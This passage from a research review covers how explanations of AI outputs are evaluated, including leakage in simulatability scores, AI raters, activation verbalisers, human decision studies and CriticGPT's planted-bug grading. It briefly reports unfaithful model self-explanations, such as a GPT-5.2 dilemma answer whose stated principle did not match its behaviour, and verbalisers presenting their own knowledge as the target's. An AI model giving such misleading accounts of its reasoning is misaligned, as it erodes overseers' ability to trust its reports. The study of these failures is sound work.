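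Adjusting for leakage can change which explanations look best. One model wrote its explanations after choosing an output. On the common-sense questions, the rater predicted 92.3% of this model's outputs using its explanations, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3, indistinguishable from zero, while the human ones scored 14.7. Asking people to rate the explanations would not have revealed this, because crowdworkers gave higher marks to explanations that leaked the output. Leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured.

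The score depends on how well T5 detects leaks. Three of the researchers acted as the rater for 600 items. They could work out the model's output from about 41% of the explanations that T5 had classed as not leaking, so the supposedly leak-free group contains many leaks.

They also tried to train models to leak less by rewarding explanations that helped the rater only when combined with the input. For the model described above, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% and the adjusted score rose to 3.1, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

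Some recent work still counts leakage in an explanation's favour. *WeNLEX* (2026) generates explanations for a chest X-ray classifier and measures their simulatability partly by how well another AI model can recover the classifier's label from the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues used the same quantity to detect leaks. *WeNLEX* also measures recovery from the image alone and from the image and explanation together. A reader can therefore calculate what the explanation adds to the image, but that difference still includes any leak.

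### What the averaging leaves in

In the made-up example, the leaking group contributes 14 of the 14.5 points. The adjustment gives that group less weight, but the comparison within it is still between a rater who has the answer and one who does not.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that if every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, the score can still be high. Suppose 999 explanations name the model's output and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the remaining one has no effect. The score, which averages the two groups, is then 15, although none of the explanations conveys anything about how the model works. The one non-leaking explanation also determines half of the score, so the score would fall sharply if that explanation misled the rater.

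An experiment by Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, suggests that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Their model judged whether a sentence agreed with a picture, contradicted it or did neither. They produced some explanations from the picture, the sentence and the model's label, and others from the label alone. The label-only explanations received a slightly higher LAS, 0.068 against 0.047. A sound measure should have scored them much lower, because an explanation written without the picture or the sentence cannot describe how the model connected the two.

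Sia and colleagues propose using the explanation to rewrite the sentence, then checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies, so no rater has to read the explanation. If the explanation is that a dog is an animal, a model that accepts "the dog is barking at the girl" should also accept "the animal is barking at the girl". On this measure, the full explanations scored 0.126 and the label-only ones −0.245. According to *RORA* (2024), the method does not extend to most language tasks because explanations in ordinary language are usually too complex to convert into logic.

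Another option is to compare each explanation with one that only reveals the label. *REV* (2022) builds such a "vacuous" explanation by combining the input and the label in a sentence, such as "the premise implies the hypothesis". A real explanation is scored only on the information it adds to that sentence.

### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues' remedy is to let the rater learn from explanations but never see one during the test. They compare the explanations to comments from a university admissions committee. An applicant who reads past applications, the decisions and the committee's reasons may become better at predicting future decisions. A comment such as "we received far too many applications" would not help with this, even though it makes clear that the application was rejected.

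This is the same separation that Hase and Bansal used, but the raters were AI models, which can learn from thousands of examples instead of 16. The raters had to predict how another model classified film reviews, and each explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review. They trained on the reviews and the model's outputs, and the training pushed them to give weight to the highlighted words.

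To test whether explanations could still pass by giving away the model's output, Pruthi and colleagues created a trivial method that highlighted the first 10% of the words if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. Anyone who knew this code could recover every output from the highlights, so the method would get a perfect score in some tests that show raters the explanations. The table gives one rater model's accuracy on new reviews without highlights.

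| Highlights during training | 1,000 training reviews | 2,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Trivial code for the output | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Words to which the model gave most attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The trivial code made the rater worse because it directed attention to the opening words regardless of what they were. Some real explanations helped, although LIME did not. The trivial code did help a simpler rater that learned to predict the highlights as a second task. After 4,000 reviews, it raised that rater's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4%. Random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training task rather than the highlights themselves. A comparison with random highlights is therefore useful even when the rater never sees explanations at test time.

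Withholding explanations does not rule out every trick. An AI rater could predict perfectly from an "explanation" that listed all of the model's internal parameters, even though no person could understand it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore restrict explanations to forms that people can read. They also recommend averaging over several kinds of rater model, because the results partly depend on how a rater learns.

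The test is also hard for people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations, then asked them to predict the model's output on 20 more without explanations. Their accuracy was 68% after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after attention-based highlights and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant. This may mean that people learn nothing from the explanations, or that 40 examples are too few to learn how a model behaves.

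### Predicting the answer to a related question

A test can also show raters the original output and ask about a slightly different input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with language models that explain their own answers. A rater model sees a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and the explaining model's answer. It then predicts that model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two characteristics, once without the explanation and once with it. Since the rater has the original answer both times, an explanation that only repeats it adds nothing.

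Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>),

where *A* is the rater's accuracy. A value of 1 means that the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative value means that they misled the rater. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the normalised gain was between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Explanations from the model itself also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the self-explanations contained some information about the particular model, and not just plausible reasons that anyone could have supplied.

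Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five rater models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The choice of related question greatly affects what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues criticise an earlier test in which a model's explanation compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The rater then had to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not mention, so the question mostly tests general knowledge.

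The positive result has not held in every study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with five rater models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models made raters no more accurate than the transcript of the model's behaviour alone did. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak raters but made strong raters less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that the two studies' results may differ because their tasks differ.

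### When AI raters ignore the explanation

AI raters make these tests cheap to run, but they also have extensive knowledge of the tasks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a rater's success comes from this knowledge. The raters predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that sorted short biographies by profession or comments by emotion. In the fullest version of the test, a language model received 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts without explanations.

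The classifier was right on half of the texts, so a rater who always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, the AI rater scored above 0.7 when it had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples, predictions or explanations. To reach 0.7, it had to agree with the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably both models found the same texts confusing, or some of the "true" labels were wrong. Either way, a score of 0.7 with explanations would be no evidence that the explanations had helped.

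Adding explanations helped only slightly with three of the four rater models and did not help with the fourth. Explanations with very different content could also lead to the same score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method presented "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class "dentist", while another presented "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the rater to imitate the classifier, even when the rater disagreed with it, generally lowered the rater's scores.

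Poché and colleagues suggest that the rater mostly solves the original task itself and makes minor changes in response to the explanations. The clearest gains came from emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the rater did less well unaided. This fits their hypothesis, but they note that it does not prove the rater ignores explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the rater did not already have.

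An evaluation can hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", to stop the rater from solving the task directly. The rater must then work out what Class_0 means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this precaution with a control they call classes-as-concepts, which explains each class using only the class's own name, so the explanation for Class_0 is "surgeon". This doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons or when it makes mistakes, but it lets the rater sort biographies by profession again. The control beat every real explanation method. Hiding the class names in the explanations as well would not fully fix this, since a word like "scalpel" could also reveal the class.

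When the meaning of the labels is hidden from raters, an explanation of any training example can reveal it, so withholding explanations at test time does not always prevent this leak. Pruthi and colleagues' raters already knew what the outputs meant, so they learned nothing new from a label in an explanation.

Poché and colleagues make several recommendations:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes in the test. If a share *q* of the items are mistakes, always giving the true label scores only 1 − *q*.
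- Include a control that only leaks the label, and do not trust a ranking in which it does well.
- Use several rater models, report their results separately and give preference to the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the rater cannot solve from what it already knows.

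The study's raters were models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Larger models would also be better at solving the tasks directly, which could make them more likely to take the shortcut.

### Descriptions that come from the input

A model's input can also reveal the answer. Some researchers use one language model, the verbaliser, to describe the internal activity of another, the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether the usual tests of this technique require any information from inside the target.

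In one common test, the target reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser must name the country's currency from the target's internal activity. But a verbaliser that can tell which country the text mentions can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore gave the same kind of language model the text and the question, without the target's internal activity. With Llama 3, this baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 64% for the verbalisation method LIT and 38% for another method, Patchscopes. With Ministral, the baseline reached 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

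The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's internal activity. Another model answered the questions from the reconstructed text and matched LIT on most tasks. For currencies, it reached 82%, against LIT's 79%. A verbaliser could therefore do well on this test by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, although the result does not prove that verbalisers work that way.

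Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by training the target on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food and country of origin. In one version, the names and attributes were both made up, so the verbaliser could not guess them. Both verbalisation methods scored zero on every attribute, even though the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the facts. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the verbaliser on the facts. LIT then gave the "correct" attribute in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, so the verbaliser was reporting its own knowledge as if it were the target's. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would be more reliable.

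### Removing both the leak and prior knowledge

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built a task for people in which neither prior knowledge nor the explanation reveals the AI's output. They generated wavy lines and added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in Class A and lines with an added valley in Class B. The random waves already contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell which peak or valley mattered.

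The explanation was a heatmap over the line that showed where the important feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Because the feature's position was unrelated to the class, raters could see the heatmap during the test and still have to examine the line to work out the model's output.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to heatmaps of different quality. A fully correct heatmap covered the true feature, and the others were shifted so that they overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 practice predictions of the AI's classification, learning the actual one after each, then 20 test predictions without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

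| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study does not establish whether a slightly inaccurate explanation is worse than a perfect one. Because every participant had a heatmap, the study also cannot show how much heatmaps help compared with no explanation, or whether the worst ones misled people.

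Individual results varied widely around the 69% average. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near chance. Many people can therefore be unable to use an explanation even when it is perfectly accurate. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% heatmap correctness, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

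Only 12 of the 23 most accurate participants described the rule correctly, while nine named a different pattern and two reported none. Some may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since the lines were abstract and unfamiliar. Others may have learned to match shapes under the highlight to classes without realising it. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so an explanation that was right about the AI was always right about the task. A real model can make mistakes, so an explanation can be right about the model but wrong about the task. People usually need to know whether an answer is true as well as what the model will say.

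## Do explanation tools help people make decisions when they must find the answer themselves?

Researchers have often tested explanation tools by asking people to predict an AI's output, even when the tools are meant for people who make decisions, such as doctors. They do this partly because realistic decisions cost more to study. Some researchers also tell participants the true answer, so that ignorance of the subject doesn't interfere with their predictions.

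*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task, using the same 24 photographs of meals for both. In the prediction task, 183 people saw each photograph with the true percentage of fat and predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. In the decision task, 102 people made that judgement themselves, without knowing the fat content. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw its recommendation, and 65 saw both the recommendation and an explanation. The AI judged 75% of the meals correctly.

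Some explanations showed four other meals that the AI had classed as similar. Others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw each type for half of the session.

| Measure | Prediction task, similar meals | Prediction task, ingredients | Decision task, similar meals | Decision task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
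| Participants who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred to see similar meals, while people who made the decision preferred to see the ingredients. But people making the decision overruled more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals, so their preference was a poor guide to which explanation helped them more. Accuracy in the prediction task did not show this difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

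The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention, because people must study the explanation to predict the AI's output but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision. When 11 people made the decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, matching the preference in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay closer attention. However, the two main experiments also differed in whether participants knew the fat content, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the answer leak. The leak was valuable, since a participant who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored about 75%, above the actual average of 64%.

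In the decision task, accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendation, and 74% when it also gave an explanation. Explanations seem to have helped, but accepting every recommendation would have produced 75% accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from people following the AI more often rather than judging its advice better.

### Fraud analysts at their own job

Professionals working on real cases provide a more demanding test. Jesus and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review purchases from an online retailer and concluded that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions, under conditions closer to their normal work.

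| Feature | 2021 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Possible decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or refer to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Uninformative explanations as a control | No | Yes |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

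The new measure, percent dollar regret, reflects the fact that mistakes differ in cost. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is

regret = (0.8 × *D* + 3 × *F*) / (4 × *L*),

where *D* is the total value of legitimate purchases that the analysts declined, *F* is the value of fraudulent purchases that they approved, and *L* is the value of all legitimate purchases. Declining a legitimate $100 purchase thus costs $80, because the customer may pay another way or may never return. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The denominator includes the future business that legitimate customers bring.

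The retailer's model gives each transaction a risk score, and analysts mostly review those in the middle of the range. Each explanation listed six features of the transaction that had supposedly influenced the score. For the control explanations, the researchers chose features that were either random or clearly irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Average time |
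|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| With random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

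The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce regret. None of the explanations significantly improved any measure of correctness over the score alone, and two of them slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per case. The analysts still felt more confident when they had real explanations.

The new measure cannot be the only reason the conclusion changed, because explanations did not raise plain accuracy either. The other possible reasons are the realistic fraud rate, the option to refer a case, and a chance result in the smaller study. The researchers changed everything at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The fraud rate in the first study may have leaked information about the answers, because analysts who noticed that half of the transactions were fraudulent had more reason to be suspicious than they would at work.

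The order of the conditions also complicates the comparison with the controls. Analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the uninformative explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help. They also received no feedback on their decisions, though they told the researchers that learning from feedback was an important part of the real job.

### Feedback after each question

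Feedback is realistic in fraud detection, but it leaks information when an aid is meant for questions that nobody can answer at the time. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual robot. Each participant received one of seven types of explanation, or none. After each question, they saw the correct answer and their running score.

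Such feedback can teach participants several things:

- How often the robot is right, and therefore how far to trust it in general.
- Which kinds of question it gets wrong, and what its explanations look like when it does.
- How good their own answers are, and therefore when to overrule it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment without feedback, proposes future designs that would separate what people learn about the AI's reliability from what they learn about their own. Silva and colleagues tried to limit learning about the AI's reliability by giving the robot a new identity and picture for every question. Participants could still learn that robots in this study were often wrong, because the practice questions included one bad suggestion and the 14 main questions included five more.

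The study can't isolate the effect of feedback because participants in every condition received it. They also answered the questions in the same order, so a change in performance over time could reflect either learning or a change in difficulty. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, including the one without explanations. The explanations may have been useless, or feedback may have taught participants so much about when to trust the robot that explanations could add little. In the second case, the information leaked by the feedback would have hidden a benefit of the explanations.

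Participants who rated the explanations more highly were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. But they gave these ratings after seeing their scores, so a good score may have improved their opinion of the explanations.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured the effect of feedback. Participants first answered 30 reasoning questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Helpful assistants always argued for the correct answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, participants trusted the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, they trusted the helpful assistants 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, so they did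 not learn to tell the two apart. Another experiment comparing groups with and without feedback showed the same pattern.

Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, so feedback mainly protected them from a bad assistant. A study that provides feedback may therefore find little over-reliance on an aid that would mislead people in deployment. The size of the effect probably depends on how much the assistants differ, and here they differed as much as possible. An assistant that is wrong one time in five would be harder to recognise from five conversations, even with feedback.

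The simplest precaution is not to tell participants whether their decisions were correct. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which participants predicted whether students would drop out, withheld this feedback because it could influence their trust in the AI.

### Placebo and oracle explanations

An explanation may change decisions regardless of its content, because it can make people look longer at a case or feel reassured. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but has no useful content, so any benefit it produces must come from something other than the content. To build an oracle explanation, researchers deliberately leak the known answer into it to see how much people could gain from an explanation that points to the truth. Oracle explanations also help researchers interpret results in which real explanations appear useless.

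Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared explanations with a placebo in a study of 796 online participants. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that estimated the price of an Airbnb listing, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. The researchers knew which model was more accurate because they tested both on New York listings but had trained one on Los Angeles listings. Some explanations showed the weights of simple models, ridge and lasso. Others used SHAP, which divides a more complex model's prediction among the features of the listing. The placebo assigned importance to features at random.

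| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, but people given random explanations as a placebo scored 60.2% on the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they relied on each model's error for the listing, which was also shown on the screen. Choosing the model with the smaller error was correct in six of the ten trials with the larger set and five of the ten with the smaller one. These rates closely match the placebo scores, although the researchers say that only a further experiment could confirm that people used the errors this way. SHAP looks much less helpful when compared with the placebo than with guessing. Its best result is 19.5 points above guessing but only 9.3 points above the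 placebo.

Placebo explanations can also make people perform worse. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. A tool that beats such a placebo may therefore be no better than having no explanation, so a study needs to compare the tool with both.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, built oracle heatmaps for two tasks. In one, participants with machine-learning experience judged which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. One model detected buses and trains, while the other was trained on mislabelled images and often responded to cars. The oracle heatmap highlighted a vehicle when a model reported a bus or train and another object when it did not, so the difference between the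 two heatmaps always indicated the answer. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output. The oracle heatmaps for this task gave strong hints but did not always reveal the answer.

| Explanation during training and test | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
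| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Even the oracle's gains were not statistically significant. The researchers divided 43 people among seven conditions, about six in each, and most of the averages had a margin of error of around ten points. The study was too small to establish a moderate benefit even from an explanation that practically gave the answer away, so its failure to find a benefit from SmoothGrad or GradCAM is weak evidence that they have none.

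Judging by their comments, participants also interpreted the oracle heatmaps in widely varying ways, although the researchers had generated the heatmaps by simple rules. Those who saw the oracle were more likely to notice that one model was responding to cars (41.7%, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations), but this did not reliably help them make better choices.

### How convincing are explanations of wrong predictions?

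Reviewers are most useful when the AI is wrong, so overall accuracy can hide the result that matters most. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2022) reported results separately for image classifiers' correct and incorrect predictions. Participants identified birds, which is difficult for non-experts, and the species names were hidden to keep them from relying on prior knowledge. They did not see the correct label either.

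In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. GradCAM and BagNet explain predictions with heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of training photographs. Fifty people assessed each method.

| Method | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
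| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But the experiment had no condition without explanations, so it does not show that the explanations caused the belief. People may accept most of a classifier's predictions anyway. The gap between the two columns is more informative, and for GradCAM it is only about five points.

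In a second task, participants saw four possible classes for an image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With GradCAM, participants chose correctly for 71.2% of the birds that the model had classified correctly, but for only 26.4% of those it had misclassified, so the explanations barely helped people correct the model's mistakes. The task was also easier than real use in one respect, because one of the four options was always correct.

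Kim and colleagues also ran a version with everyday photographs in which participants did see the true label. Seeing the label slightly lowered their accuracy in most cases, for example from 51.2% to 49.2% for images that the GradCAM model had classified correctly. The researchers suggest that the label led people to favour heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, although such heatmaps were not a reliable sign of a correct prediction.

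### How much could an explanation have helped?

A small gain may mean that people used an explanation badly, or that there was little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to distinguish these cases. Their method starts from a set of possible facts *s*, such as whether a hotel review is fake, a set of possible decisions *a*, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information *v* accompanies each fact and always makes the best decision. Its expected score is

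*R*<sub>V</sub> = E<sub>v</sub>[ max<sub>a</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*] ].

No one with only this information can do better on average. The ideal decision-maker scores *R*<sub>∅</sub> when it knows only the base rates. The method uses these scores to calculate three quantities.

- The **theoretic value** is *R*<sub>X</sub> − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, where *X* is everything known about the case. It is the most that anyone could gain by using the case's details.
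- The **complementary value** is *R*<sub>X</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>, where *A* is the decision that people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information those decisions leave out.
- The **behavioural value** is the average score that people actually achieve with the explanation minus their average score without it.

Suppose that half of a set of reviews are fake and that an ideal decision-maker could classify 90% of them correctly from the text. The theoretic value is 40 percentage points, because guessing would get 50% right. If an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 68%, its behavioural value is eight points, a fifth of the theoretic value.

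Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already has both. Such explanations can still help real people because they overlook information or find it hard to use. Calculating an explanation's value requires known answers, but participants never need to see them.

They applied the method to two earlier studies. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the second, people given one of four types of explanation judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive.

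| Task and explanation | Behavioural value in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews, heatmap | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive reviews, similar examples | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive reviews, random heatmap | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews, four types | 0 to 1 |
| Beer reviews, four types | −2 to 0 |

In the deception study, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, leaving plenty of room for improvement. But random heatmaps produced a gain of seven points, and their interval overlaps with that of the real heatmaps, so much of the apparent benefit may have had nothing to do with what the heatmaps highlighted. In the study of positive and negative reviews, the explanations contained little information beyond what people's own decisions already captured. Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations would have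 revealed this before the full experiment.

The limits are harder to estimate for text and images than for simple data. Almost every text is unique, so if each one were treated separately, the ideal decision-maker's calculated accuracy would be perfect. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, so the estimates depend on how they group them. Strictly speaking, the upper limit holds only if participants also see the grouped information, which would not have been possible in the two earlier studies.

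The method also works with an AI rater. Guo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The rater's accuracy rose by four points with five features and not at all with one. The available information stopped increasing after three features, so the rater was not using all of it.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

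Recent studies more often compare explanations with the AI's answer alone, which is necessary to measure what an explanation adds. Most have found that it adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on AI advice alone. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports that AI support with explanations had limited impact on doctors' diagnoses of genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, although the doctors considered it useful.

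Explanations can increase confidence without increasing accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

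Some results are positive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not, so the radiologists who saw reasoning also received better diagnoses.

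Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. The advantage remained when they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. The second analysis discarded cases in which the AI's help may have mattered most, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

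Explanations may work better when people can check them at a glance. In one factory experiment, heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and sound products, from 88.6% to 96.3%, according to AI-written study material in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026). This is a second-hand summary, but the result is plausible because an inspector can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see whether a component is missing.

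Evidence from everyday use is still scarce. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report a warning from a research seminar that many studies of explanations never involve people. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for medical imaging at the bedside and in similar settings, and none had tested whether explanations influenced clinical decisions. Even when a hospital uses a system that explains its outputs, the explanations may be tested outside routine care. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has had an AI system that recommends and explains insulin doses since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) measured what the explanations add using eight clinicians, the records of 40 patients, and an expert panel whose doses served as the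 ground truth.

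## What happens when AI-written critiques are graded by people who know the error?

Researchers who know the error in an output can easily check whether a critique names it, while a reader in deployment has to decide whether to believe the critique.

OpenAI built CriticGPT on GPT-4 in 2024 to help with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If the raters miss bugs, the model learns from their mistakes. Much stronger models exist now, so CriticGPT's scores are mainly of historical interest, but McAleese and colleagues describe their grading method in detail, including its weak points.

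### Planting and grading a bug

Most of the training data came from a procedure called tampering, in which one contractor did all of the following.

1. The contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug. In one example, a function that made *n* separate empty lists became a function that made *n* references to the same list, so a change to one list would change them all.
2. The contractor checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
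3. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. This text is the reference description.
4. The contractor compared three AI critiques with a fourth made from their own description. They rated whether each critique named the bug, missed other severe problems, or included trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it was overall.

A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

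Contractors typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent graders did, so the researchers did not let anyone grade their own critiques. They also hid whether a person or a model had written each critique. But the graders still saw the reference description, so they knew what the error was.

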